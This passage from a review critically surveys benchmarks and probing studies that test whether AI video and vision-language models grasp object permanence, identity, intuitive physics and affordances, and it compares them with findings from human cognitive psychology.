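| Objects that never move | 93.8 | 90.6 | 0–30 | 18 |
| Objects at random positions | 88.7 | 91.0 | 0–30 | 58 |

*All figures are percentages. The minimum rule takes the lowest surprise over several context lengths.*

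Training without the container task raised the IntPhys score at least as much as training with it, but left the model unable to predict that a ball would stay in a box. That alone is not a strong objection to IntPhys, which hides objects behind screens and is not presented as a test of containers. A stronger objection is that the model trained on objects that never move scored 93.8% on IntPhys, yet predicted the presence of a hidden moving ball in only 18% of scenes after a second. Even training on random positions raised the score by 4.5 points, so about half of the gain from the moving scenes may have come from adapting to simple computer graphics.

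However, the belief probe has a similar weakness. After each of the three kinds of control training, including the one in which no object ever persisted, the model kept a still ball in 88–100% of scenes. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that on these scenes their probe can't separate learned persistence from familiarity with the graphics and a habit of copying. The container-trained model also failed to revise its strong expectation in light of evidence. It went on predicting the ball for over a second when the end of the clip showed that the ball was gone.

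Training on natural video also changed how the model handled hidden objects. When trained with one method of masking (hiding parts of the video), a smaller V-JEPA 2 kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but usually lost a still one. When trained with a mixture of masking methods, it kept a still ball to the end of the test, about 3.5 seconds, but tended to freeze a moving ball where it was last seen. The first behavior is closer to extrapolation and the second to copying. The original failure is therefore not inevitable for models that predict representations.

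All the main results come from one renderer, with a ball moving along one row at one speed. Most concern a single model family, and Xie and Alanwar did not check the probe on a model with built-in memory, which ought to pass it. Garrido and colleagues used the minimum rule, and Xie and Alanwar's version of that rule gave the untrained model 70.0%, far below the 87–98% published for V-JEPA models. The control models also ranked differently under different rules. The findings are good evidence that a rise in an IntPhys score need not come from better permanence, but they don't show what the published scores measure.

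### A coin in a closed hand

For a more natural test, Xie and Alanwar pasted digital coins into real videos of hands. The coin was either in the palm when the hand closed, removed 0.8 seconds earlier, or never there. In this test, the encoder itself lost information about the coin. A classifier detected the coin with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but with only 56–59% once the hand had closed.

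They first trained the predictor on two cases, a coin in the hand and no coin. It predicted a coin in 75% of the hands that held one and in 100% of the hands from which it had been removed. It had learned that a hand that once held a coin will reveal one. The model predicted coins in the right hands and nowhere else only after they also trained the encoder and included removed coins and boxes. This worked on new clips, including a few from people it had not seen in training, but there were only 12 such clips. On footage of magicians' hands, the model still predicted a coin in about 40% of the cases where it had been removed. Its IntPhys score fell to around 30%, well below chance.

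### Hidden objects in generated video

Video generators allow a more direct test, since they have to show what happens to a hidden object. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, designed 150 kinds of animated scene, 90 for permanence and 60 for solidity. Each video stops just before the important event, and a model must generate the rest. For example, balls must come out of a tunnel in the right lanes, or a ball must stay under its cup while a turntable carries the cup around.

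Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.5 million of these scenes. Twenty people then compared its videos with those of 13 other systems, two at a time. The results give each system an Elo rating, as in chess, with an average of 1,500. The trained model came third with 1,680, behind Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which tied at 1,724. The next-best system that continues a video from its last frame, Grok Imagine, got 1,457. That gap means people would prefer the trained model to Grok Imagine about 78% of the time.

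Several limitations weaken this as evidence for permanence training. The test scenes came from the same 150 designs as the training scenes, and the comparison did not include Cosmos3-Nano, the model from which the trained model started. Many of the other systems edit existing footage frame by frame, so they are poorly suited to showing what happens next. The raters judged natural motion and agreement with the text as well as permanence. Because Elo ratings are relative, they don't show how often even the best system kept track of a hidden object.

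The individual failures are still informative. In the turntable scene, three identical cups turn through 180 degrees, which carries the ball under the front cup to the back. Seedance 2.5 rotated the cups correctly, but then showed the cup now at the front being lifted, with the ball underneath. It had kept the ball's old position rather than its connection with the cup. Copying the last view of the ball would produce a similar result.

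Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, hide objects by turning the camera away. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when it turns back. The researchers tested 23 video generators on 25 families of scenes, producing 9,600 videos. A vision-language model scored the videos from 0 to 1 by answering yes-or-no questions about them, and the researchers checked its scores against human judgements.

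Only 2,073 of the videos hid the object and brought it back clearly enough to be judged. Lu and colleagues conclude that generators show a returning object in the state it was in when it left view, instead of continuing the event while it is hidden. Generators handled changes in place, such as folding or tipping over, less well than changes of position. Gen3C scored 0.71 for objects that moved and 0.56 for objects that changed in place. Larger models did no better. Increasing one model from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its score for returned objects from 0.66 to 0.62.

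| Generator | Videos with a clear return | State score while visible | State score on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 73% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ReCamMaster | 59% | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Kling v2.6 | 3% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

These scores do not clearly show that the loss happens while the object is out of view. For 14 of the 23 generators, the state score was higher after the return than while the object was visible. The comparison is rough because the two scores cover different sets of videos, but many generators evidently had trouble with the event even when the camera was on it. The test also requires more than permanence. A cat that is still on the floor when the camera returns has continued to exist, and the error is that its jump did not continue while the camera was away.

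*Persistent Computational State* (Lin, 2026) offers another explanation for some lost objects. The software that runs these generators often discards the model's internal state between a user's requests, on the assumption that it can be recomputed. If it can't, the software may cause the object to disappear. This could matter a great deal for interactive worlds that users explore over many requests, but it would not explain an object lost within a single uninterrupted clip.

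### Object files and counting by motion or kind

A viewer has to connect two separate views to recognise that the ball coming out of a tunnel is the one that went in. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that vision does this with object files, each a temporary record that stays attached to a thing as it moves and collects information about it. The viewer finds the right file mainly by where the thing is and how it got there. The thing's colour, shape and kind are entries in the file, and they can change without the viewer opening a new one. Someone watching a speck in the sky can take it for a bird and then for a plane, but see it as one thing throughout.

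In one set of experiments, viewers briefly saw letters inside separate shapes. The letters vanished, the shapes moved, and a letter appeared in one of them. Viewers named it faster if the same shape had contained that letter before than if a different shape had. The letter had been on the screen in both cases, so seeing it recently could not explain the difference. The viewers seemed to have stored each letter with its shape and kept the two linked as the shape moved.

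Fei Xu and Susan Carey asked in 1996 what babies use to decide how many objects there are. A toy, such as a duck, came out from one side of a screen and went back behind it. Then a different toy, such as a ball, did the same on the other side. When the screen dropped, there were either two toys or one. Adults would be surprised to see only one, because a duck doesn't turn into a ball. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the single toy than their ordinary preferences would predict, but ten-month-olds did not.

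The ten-month-olds did expect two toys if they had first seen both at once, on opposite sides of the screen. So they could remember two hidden objects, but seemed to count them by place and motion rather than by kind. Researchers dispute when babies begin to use appearance, since Teresa Wilcox and Renée Baillargeon later found that younger babies could do so in simpler displays. Peters and Kriegeskorte suggested in 2019 that findings like object files could serve as benchmarks for neural networks, and the closest tests now in use are games with cups.

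### Identical cups

In a shell game, a ball goes under one of several identical cups, which then change places. Because the cups look the same, a player has to follow the one hiding the ball. The Perception Test, a widely used video benchmark, includes filmed shell games. But Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, found that in some of these videos the cups were transparent, looked different from one another, or never moved. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set of games. On games with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%, slightly below chance.

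Liu and Lee made their own benchmark, VET-Bench, with three identical cups or cards and five swaps. All the existing models they tested scored near chance. Without swaps, most models were almost perfect, but scores dropped sharply after just one. Liu and Lee describe the games without swaps as tests of permanence alone, but they may not test even that, since a model can pass by reporting where the ball was in the opening frames.

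Liu and Lee also give a theoretical reason for the difficulty. Each swap is a permutation of the cups, and the answer depends on applying all the swaps in order. They prove that this problem is NC¹-complete for five or more identical objects. A transformer with a fixed number of layers is thought to be unable to solve such problems for arbitrarily long videos unless it writes down intermediate steps. The proof doesn't cover their benchmark, which has only three cups, but later experiments suggest that a similar limit applies there.

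*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models run in November. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The 50-swap games show each swap as a still image.

| Accuracy (%), chance 33.3 | 5 cup swaps | 16 cup swaps | 50 swaps in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32 | 42 | 32 |
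| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 96 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, thinking | 84 | 78 | 97 |
| Qwen3.5-4B trained on the game | 100 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM | 100 | 91 | 99 |

Current models can therefore solve short games if they write down where the ball is after each swap. Qwen3.5-4B learned to solve games without writing down the positions, but only short ones. Ye and colleagues used classifiers to find where in the network the ball's position could be read. This point moved about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps there were no layers left. RecurrentVLM, the same model modified so that each attention layer can use its own earlier output, kept the position readable at the same layer for 100 swaps.

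A written list of positions works rather like an object file, because it connects the cup at the end with the cup at the start by its path. People don't do this in words, but that doesn't affect the comparison. The game is a weak test of permanence, though, because the cups stay visible throughout. Once a player knows which cup covers the ball, following that cup is enough. One system scored 100% on VET-Bench by using SAM 2 to follow the cups.

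### Containers and tracking scores

CATER (Girdhar and Ramanan, 2019) is an older test that hides objects in more complicated ways. Its animated videos show a small golden object, the "snitch", among cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. A cone can cover the snitch and slide away with it, and a larger cone can cover the first. The model has to predict which grid cell the snitch is in when the video ends.

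The final answer can be easy because the snitch is often visible again by then. Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Object Permanence from Video*, therefore made LA-CATER, in which a model has to locate the snitch in every frame. They label each frame by whether the snitch is visible, behind something, inside a still container or inside a moving one. The score is the average overlap per frame between the predicted and correct boxes around the snitch.

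Separate scores for the four situations are valuable because the overall average mostly reflects frames in which the snitch is visible. These make up 64% of the test frames, while those in which it is inside a moving container make up only 4%. A system that located the snitch perfectly when it was visible and failed on all other frames would average 64%. Shamsian and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule that, when the snitch disappears, follows whatever object is closest to where it was last seen. The rule scored 56% on frames with a moving container, against 34% for a standard tracker used in a similar way. It includes no information about what containers do, and works because a cone that has just covered the snitch is usually the nearest object to it.

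These tests measure whether a model updates a hidden object's location when its container moves, the part of permanence that V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos lacked. They measure much less of identity. No two objects in an LA-CATER video look the same, so a model that loses track of the snitch can recognise it by its golden colour when it reappears, which a person could also do without an object file.

Average tracking scores can also hide a mistake about identity. A tracker that follows the right cup for 270 frames of a 300-frame video and then switches to an identical neighbour can still average 90% overlap, even though it ends on the wrong cup. A shell game detects this error, but guessing gives the right answer a third of the time, so the two scores are more useful together. Neither tests what Xu and Carey tested, because all the objects are in view at the start and the model never has to work out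 from two separate appearances whether there is one object or two.

### Same amount and same object

In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) test something that sounds close to identity. Their benchmark is based on Piaget's conservation tasks, in which a child judges whether pouring water into a thinner glass changes how much there is. In 192 videos, the number, length, size or volume of something stays the same while its appearance changes. In another 192 closely matched videos, the quantity does change.

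People answered 98% of a sample of the questions correctly. The 112 vision-language models scored between about 20% and 69%, where guessing gives 33%. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, which suggests that many were just biased toward answering "the same". Luo and colleagues tested this by replacing the pictures with blank ones. On questions where "the same" was correct, models then gave that answer 86% of the time, compared with about 60% with the real pictures.

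Only three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got both videos in a pair right more than a third of the time. Luo and colleagues treat a third as chance, but a model guessing among three options would get both right only one time in nine. Some of the other models may therefore have done better than guessing. These three are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are more useful as a warning about one-sided questions than as a measure of current ability.

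The benchmark's questions are about amount. They have some connection with identity, because a model might need to treat the water in the second glass as the water from the first to answer the volume questions. But if someone secretly replaced a lump of playdough with another of exactly the same size, the amount would not change. A model could get full marks without ever having to distinguish the original lump from a replacement of the same size.

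## Intuitive physics: predicting what objects will do

People have untaught expectations about how objects move and collide, and how they support and contain one another. Psychologists call these expectations intuitive physics. AI researchers also use the term for accurate simulation of physical law and for generating video that looks right. A system can have any one of these three without the others.

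### A toppling stack

Suppose someone nudges a stack of six wooden blocks. A three-year-old expects the stack to fall and leave six blocks on the floor. She would be surprised if one sank into the carpet, but she couldn't say where each will land. A physics engine, the software that computes motion in video games, can calculate where every block will land from its position, mass and friction. It would work just as well with gravity switched off. A video generator might show convincing wood grain and soft shadows, but merge two blocks as they fall so that only five land.

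People's ratings of a video's physics can also differ from their ratings of its realism. In *PhysLoop*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulations of events such as a glass falling and breaking. People then rated videos without knowing which system had made them. Plain pictures from the simulator averaged 3.94 for physics but 2.59 for realism, while the video generator Seedance 2.5 scored 3.80 for physics and 4.29 for realism.

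### Mental simulation and its critics

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) propose in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that resembles game software but is approximate and probabilistic. On this theory, someone who looks at a stack of blocks forms a rough model of it and simulates what will happen next a few times, with slightly different guesses about whatever she can't see exactly. The more often the stack falls in these simulations, the more confident she is that it will fall. They report that a single model of this kind fits people's judgements in five different tasks and reproduces several illusions and biases.

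Mistaken predictions are therefore not necessarily evidence against the theory. For example, a stack with three joints will stand if, at each joint, the centre of mass of everything above lies 2 mm inside the supporting edge. If a viewer's estimates of that position have a standard deviation of 5 mm, she will put the centre of mass beyond the edge at any one joint about 34% of the time. If her errors are independent, at least one joint fails in 72% of her simulation runs, so she will expect the stable stack to fall.

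*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery et al., 2020) found that participants who watched videos of physical scenes consistently rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone. This error is harder to explain, because a simulator that counts outcomes from one set of runs can't make it. If a ball hits a block in six runs out of ten, it can't hit the block and then roll off the table in seven. A viewer who ran new simulations for each question might sometimes make the error by chance, but it wouldn't appear consistently across people.

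A defender of the theory could reply that people simulate only the objects they think matter, and that mentioning a second event makes them include more of the scene. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender could then attribute almost any error to something the viewer left out of the simulation. People may well simulate some events and judge others by simpler rules.

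### Physical truth or human judgement

The precarious stack will stand, but most people might expect it to fall, so whoever writes a benchmark's answer key has to decide which answer to count as correct. A robot that stacks dishes needs to predict what the stack will actually do, but a psychologist modeling the human mind needs a system that makes the same mistake people do.

The best items for deciding whether a system has intuitive physics in the psychologists' sense are those where truth and human judgement agree, such as whether falling blocks can merge. A system that gets these wrong lacks something that people have. Where the two disagree, researchers can score the same answers against both the physical outcome and people's judgements. A system that is right about the precarious stack may predict physical outcomes better than people do, but that doesn't make it a better model of human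 judgement.

### Physion and ready-made objects

Physion (Bear et al., 2021) allows both kinds of scoring because people and models answer the same question about the same simulated videos. Each video shows the beginning of an event, and the question is whether one marked object will touch another. The videos cover eight kinds of scene: dominoes, support, collision, containment, dropping, rolling, linked objects and draped cloth.

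Models given only video fell well short of people. Models given the true physical state of the scene did much better. For the stack of blocks, such a model would receive each block's position, shape and parts. It would not have to decide whether two touching blocks are one thing or two, or work out the shape of a block half hidden behind another. The researchers have already solved these problems of grouping and permanence for the model.

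The advantage of these models suggests that predicting motion was less of an obstacle than getting a usable description of the objects from the picture. It doesn't show which part of the description was missing, since the true state also includes exact depths and hidden positions. The results are too old to reveal much about current video models.

Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorldBench* that a yes-or-no answer to the contact question gives developers little guidance. The answer can also be right for the wrong reason. A model might predict that a ball will sink through a table and touch a cup underneath, when the ball actually rolls off the edge and hits the cup from the side.

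*A benchmark dataset for perceiving object spatial relationships* (Woo, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) tests support, containment, attachment, occlusion and covering without asking for a prediction. Each trial starts with a sample picture, such as a book supporting a vase. The viewer then picks which of two other pictures shows the same relation, although the objects, viewpoint and background are all different. Guessing gives 50%, and forty people averaged 97%. The best model, an image-recognition network, got 67.5%, and V-JEPA scored no higher.

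Those models had no training on the relations, so they may contain the information in a form that the matching task did not bring out. The test also mixes occlusion, which can change when the viewer walks round the table, with support, which does not. A system that recognises that a book is supporting a vase might still not expect the vase to fall when someone pulls the book away.

### Physics-IQ: matching a filmed event

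Video generators can show what they predict. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* introduced Physics-IQ, which consists of 66 real experiments, each filmed from three angles and performed twice. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes. The generator gets a written description and either a single frame or up to three seconds of film, and has to produce the next five seconds. Software compares the result with the real film in four ways:

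- Spatial overlap compares where anything moved at any time.
- Spatiotemporal overlap compares where things moved, frame by frame.
- Weighted spatial overlap also takes into account how much movement there was in each place.
- Mean squared error compares the colours of corresponding pixels.

The second film of an experiment sets the maximum score, because real dominoes never fall exactly the same way twice. Two real films of the same experiment had an average spatial overlap of only 0.678. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches the first film as well as the second film does.

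The best of the eight original systems scored 29.5. Sora scored 10.0, although its videos were the hardest for a language model to distinguish from real ones. Some of this gap is unrelated to physics, because Sora often inserted cuts and moved the camera despite instructions not to. Eight systems are also too few to establish that visual realism and physical accuracy are unrelated in general.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark and found problems with more than half of the test items. Of the 198 prompts, 69 were unclear or wrong. In 59 of the videos, the software had picked up movement that was not part of the experiment, such as the turning of a piece of apparatus. They corrected these items and also changed the formula. For each video, the new score is

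*s* = ¼ [*r*<sub>MSE</sub>/*v*<sub>MSE</sub> + Σ *v*<sub>M</sub>/*r*<sub>M</sub>].

The sum runs over the three overlap measures. Each *v* compares the generated video with the first film, and each *r* compares the second film with the first. Any ratio above 1 counts as 1. Suppose the generated video's overlaps are 50%, 20% and 30% of the second film's, and its pixel error is 0.010, compared with 0.002 for the second film. The score is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2)/4, or 0.30.

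The original formula subtracted only a small amount for pixel error, 0.008 in this example. Pixel error now makes up a quarter of the score, so a generator that gets every movement right but changes the colour of the table loses more than before. Correcting the films and prompts changed the order of the six generators that Rädsch and colleagues tested, but the new formula alone did not. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third and P-Video from fourth to last. The old and new rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.46, where 1 means the same order. A product's score can also change over time. Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025.

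Scores have risen a good deal since the first tests. The table lists the two versions of the benchmark separately because they are not comparable.

| System | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Best system in the first tests | 29.5 | – |
| Cosmos 3, starting from an image | 43.8 | – |
| Cosmos 3, starting from video | 59.7 | – |
| Seedance 2.5 | – | 48.1 |
| Gemini Omni | – | 31.7 |
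| MiniMax H3 | – | 28.1 |

The Cosmos figures come from *Cosmos 3* (2026). When its developers generated several videos and used an automatic score to choose among them, the results rose to 48.9 when the model started from an image and 63.4 when it started from video. The model can evidently produce better continuations than it usually does. Chen and colleagues reported the other three scores in November.

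They also had GPT-6 Astra write a simulation and a video generator redraw it to look realistic. This raised Seedance's score from 48.1 to 52.1 and H3's from 28.1 to 39.1, but lowered Gemini Omni's from 31.7 to 12.1. On a different set of tasks, people rated Gemini Omni's physics higher with the simulation (3.53) than without it (3.11). The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but a video can probably follow the laws of physics and still be a poor match for a particular film.

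Physics-IQ rewards predicting the actual outcome, and a violation of solidity lowers the score only through the pixels it changes. If the real blocks in the toppling stack fall to the left and the generated ones fall to the right, the overlap may be close to zero, even though every generated block stays solid and lands properly. The overlap could be high if the generated blocks fall to the left but sink slightly into the floor.

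### WorldBench: measuring gravity from video

Physics-IQ scenes often involve several physical principles at once. Upadhyay and colleagues instead built WorldBench from scenes that each test a single concept, so that failures would be easier to diagnose. One part of the benchmark covers motion, permanence, support and perspective. A model continues a short video, the segmenter SAM2 tracks each object through the generated frames, and the score is the overlap between the tracked outline and the correct one.

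In the filmed scenes, five Cosmos models scored between 0.31 and 0.37 on permanence and between 0.64 and 0.76 on support. The higher scores don't show that the models understand support better, because overlap tends to be high for large things that hardly move and low for small things that move fast, whatever principle the scene tests. Also, while a ball is completely behind a column, it has no visible outline to compare, so the score depends on what the model shows before and after.

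The other part of WorldBench measures physical constants. To estimate gravity, the researchers track a falling object and fit a curve to its positions. To estimate friction, they let a block slide down a ramp at angle *θ*, measure its acceleration *a*, and calculate

*μ* = (*g* sin *θ* − *a*) / (*g* cos *θ*).

On a 30-degree ramp, an acceleration of 2.4 m/s² gives a friction coefficient of about 0.29. On real films, the method gave an acceleration of 9.78 m/s² for an object in free fall, close to the true value of 9.81.

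Generated videos were much less accurate. The table shows the average acceleration in continuations of simulated scenes, with the standard deviation.

| Model | Dropped object (m/s²) | Thrown object (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 9.81 | 9.81 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 4.6 ± 3.7 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 2.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 0.1 ± 1.0 |
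| CogVideoX | −0.2 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 1.6 |

Cosmos 2.5 started from video of the object in motion, while the other four models started from a single image. Even with this advantage, its results varied widely from video to video. Upadhyay and colleagues note that most of the paths looked realistic even when the acceleration was wrong.

Slow motion could explain part of this. If a video plays at a fraction *k* of real speed, the path keeps its shape but the measured acceleration is *k*² times the true one. A physically correct fall played at 77% of normal speed would give Kling's 5.8 m/s², and Chen and colleagues list unintended slow motion among the common faults of generated video. Whatever the cause, the error is a serious problem for an engineer who wants to train a robot on such videos. But a person watching a slightly slow film of a falling cup wouldn't conclude that the film-maker knows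 nothing about falling. The expectations that Spelke describes do not include a value for gravity, so these measurements concern physical law much more than intuitive physics.

### LikePhys: which video the model finds more likely

A third method avoids judging generated videos at all. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, adapted the matched pairs of IntPhys to diffusion models, the most common kind of video generator. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from videos, and it generally does this better for videos that resemble its training data. The test has four steps:

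1. The researchers render possible and impossible versions of an event, such as a ball that bounces normally and one that bounces higher than the point it fell from.
2. They add the same noise to both videos.
3. The model predicts the noise, and they measure its error *L* at ten noise levels.
4. They count a mistake if the error for the possible video *x*⁺ is at least as large as the error for the impossible video *x*⁻.

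The plausibility preference error (PPE) is the share of pairs with a mistake:

PPE = average of 1[*L*(*x*⁺) ≥ *L*(*x*⁻)].

Two possible and three impossible versions of a scene make six pairs. If the model gets two of them wrong, its PPE for that scene is 33%, while guessing would give 50%.

Hunyuan T2V, the best of the 12 models, had an average error of 43.6% across 12 scenes. Error varied widely between scenes. The larger version of Wan 2.1 was wrong on 13.3% of the pendulum pairs but 56.7% of the pairs with a dropped ball. For the dropped ball, an everyday event, the average error across all 12 models was 52.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

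Several models preferred the impossible version of a waving cloth more than 80% of the time, far more often than they would by guessing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an impossible event can be visually simpler than a possible one, and so easier to model. The same bias could lower a model's error on other scenes, so a low error is harder to interpret. However, PPE had almost no correlation with the attractiveness of a model's videos (−0.05), and it agreed moderately with people's ratings of their physics (a Kendall correlation of 0.44).

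The method needs access to a model's noise predictions, so outsiders can't apply it to closed systems such as Seedance or Kling. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may be well below what the best generators of late 2026 would get.

### Physical information inside the model

A video generator may contain information about physics that its videos do not show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* looked for such information in three diffusion models. The researchers took videos of possible and impossible events from IntPhys and InfLevel. They ran each model's generating process backwards, from the finished video to the noise it could have started from, and recorded the activity of every layer. They then trained linear probes to tell from this activity whether an event was possible.

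Probes on the smallest model, WAN-1.3B, averaged 81%, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input did no better than chance, so the models' processing had made the information accessible. For videos of a thrown ball, simple probes also recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting speed nearly as well.

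According to the paper's subtitle, the models "know more than they show", but its main experiments do not directly compare what a model knows with what it generates. The probes were tested on benchmark videos, and the evidence that generators break physical laws comes mostly from other studies. Nobody showed that a model represented a particular block as solid and then drew another block passing through it. Judging a finished video is also easier than making one, so a model may be able to detect errors that it can't avoid making.

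In *The Invisible Hand*, LTX did better than V-JEPA 2. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking in *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* when they probed several layers of V-JEPA, VideoMAE and the generator LTX-Video. On IntPhys 2, they counted a scene as correct only if the probe rated both possible videos above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. V-JEPA 2.1 got 66.7%, and LTX-Video was more than 19 points behind.

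The studies used different benchmarks, and the probe behind the V-JEPA score could combine information across time, which a linear probe on averaged activity can't do. Scores also depend on how the activity is obtained. In *The Invisible Hand*, accuracy fell from 82% to 57% when the researchers ran the process backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, although the reconstructed videos still looked right. A probe score therefore doesn't simply measure how much physics a model contains. But both studies found the information weakest in the early layers, and Punzo and colleagues found that shuffling the frames lowered the scores substantially, so their probes must have relied partly on the order of events.

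*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* tested whether VideoMAE uses such information by altering it. A linear probe at the model's fifth layer (counting from zero) calculates *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the layer's activity and a high value indicates an impossible event. The researcher added *α*·*w*/|*w*| to *h*. A positive *α* raised the probe's estimated probability that the event was impossible from about 0.6 to 1, and a negative *α* lowered it to 0.

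This result follows from the arithmetic, since adding *α**w*/|*w*| raises the probe's value by *α*|*w*|, whatever *w* represents. Changes to layers after the fifth had no effect because the probe reads the fifth layer before the later ones run. Changes to earlier layers did carry forward to the probe, which is slightly more informative. But the model produced no video, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction affects the model's predictions.

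*The Invisible Hand* comes closer to such a test. It added noise to one layer at a time while the model generated a video, then used its probes to judge the result. In WAN-1.3B, noise in the early layers did the most damage, although the physical information was easiest to read much later in the network. However, noise in an early layer might spoil the whole picture, and the probes might respond to that. A better experiment would change only one piece of physical information, such as how fast a ball is falling, then measure the ball in the generated video with a separate method such as WorldBench's.

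A generator that produces bad output is a poor simulator, even if it encodes the correct physics internally. Bad output is weaker evidence that the model lacks a capacity, because the model may have failed to follow the prompt, or its next video might have been better. But a successful probe doesn't outweigh bad output until someone shows that the model relies on the information the probe detected.

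### What is mixed into the scores

The tests cover expectations about solid objects unevenly, and most of them combine these with something else.

| Test | Expectations about objects | Also affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Physion | Contact, support, containment, rolling | Draped cloth |
| Woo and colleagues | Support, containment, attachment | Occlusion, which depends on viewpoint |
| Physics-IQ | Collision, falling, some permanence | Fluids, heat, light, magnetism, camera movement, colour |
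| LikePhys | Collision, falling, sliding, swinging | Cloth, fluids, shadows |
| WorldBench | Falling, permanence, support | Perspective, physical constants, errors by SAM2 |

Fluids and shadows are part of physics, but they don't follow Spelke's principles. Water, for example, splits when it hits a rock. A model that treated everything as cohesive would do well on blocks and badly on rivers. A model that didn't represent cohesion might do the reverse, and the two could get the same average score.

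LikePhys reports results for each scene, so readers can compare models on the solid-body scenes alone. Hunyuan T2V and the larger Wan 2.1 have nearly the same overall error, 43.6% and 43.8%. On the five scenes with solid bodies, however, Hunyuan averages 36.3% and Wan 43.3%. Their overall scores are close mainly because Wan did much better on a waving cloth, a falling droplet and one of the two shadow scenes.

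## Affordances: what an object allows a particular body to do

An affordance is a relation between an object and a body, so the same stair can be climbable for one agent and not for another. Many AI tests of affordances never vary the body. They include questions about where to hold a wine glass or what a compass is for, with a human adult as the implied user.

### Function, appearance and association

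People easily confuse an affordance with an object's purpose, a part that looks graspable, or a verb that often goes with the object's name. For an adult with an ordinary cup, all of these suggest the same use, because people make cups for drinking, the handle looks easy to hold, and "drink" often appears near "cup" in text.

A cup can afford different actions to different animals even though its physical properties stay the same. A house spider that falls into an empty glazed cup usually can't climb out because its feet slip on the smooth sides, but a jumping spider can walk straight up because fine hairs on its feet cling to smooth surfaces.

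Psychologists can measure where an action stops being possible. In *Perceiving affordances*, Warren (1984) varied stair height relative to people's leg length. A biomechanical model predicted the height at which people stopped judging a stair climbable, and the measured energy they used while climbing predicted the height they preferred. OUHSC's short summary, *Climbability*, puts the boundary at 88% of leg length, though it describes the task as sitting rather than climbing.

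By that rule, an adult with 80 cm legs would judge steps of up to about 70 cm climbable, and a toddler with 34 cm legs would judge steps of up to about 30 cm climbable. A 45 cm ledge would therefore be climbable for the adult but not for the toddler. Balance and climbing method also matter, since a toddler may lack the balance for much lower steps or may get up a higher one on hands and knees. Franchak and Adolph (2014) note that researchers commonly assess each person's threshold separately, though they define it in different ways.

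A chair used as a ladder shows how affordances differ from function. People make chairs for sitting, but an adult can also stand on a sturdy one to reach a high shelf. A swivel chair has the same function and a similar name, but is dangerous to stand on. Even a sturdy chair is little use for reaching the shelf to a toddler who struggles to climb onto the seat.

### Whether seeing a handle prepares the hand

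*On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions* (Tucker and Ellis, 1998) tested whether people begin to prepare an action just by seeing an object. People viewed photographs of common graspable objects and pressed a left or right key to say whether each object was upright or upside down. They responded faster when the object's handle pointed towards the hand they had to use, even though the handle's direction was irrelevant to the task. In another experiment, people responded by turning their wrist one way or the other, and the objects were ones that a person would turn the wrist in one of those directions to grasp. Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object automatically readies parts of the actions it affords, before the viewer intends to act.

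The effect is small. Azaad, Laham and Shields (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect*, combined 88 results from 2,359 people and estimated a standardised effect of 0.106. This corresponds to about 10 milliseconds, according to Warman, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?*

Warman and colleagues also ran two experiments with 68 people in each. In one, people had to keep looking at the centre of the object, and the effect disappeared, with responses averaging 623 ms whether or not the handle matched the hand. In the other, they looked at a point above or below the object. When the object was in the lower part of their view, they were 13 ms faster and made fewer mistakes if the handle matched. When it was in the upper part, there was no significant difference. This fits the idea that people were preparing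 to grasp the object, since they mostly handle things in the lower part of their view. Warman and colleagues had predicted this result, but they can only speculate about why the effect vanished when people looked straight at the object.

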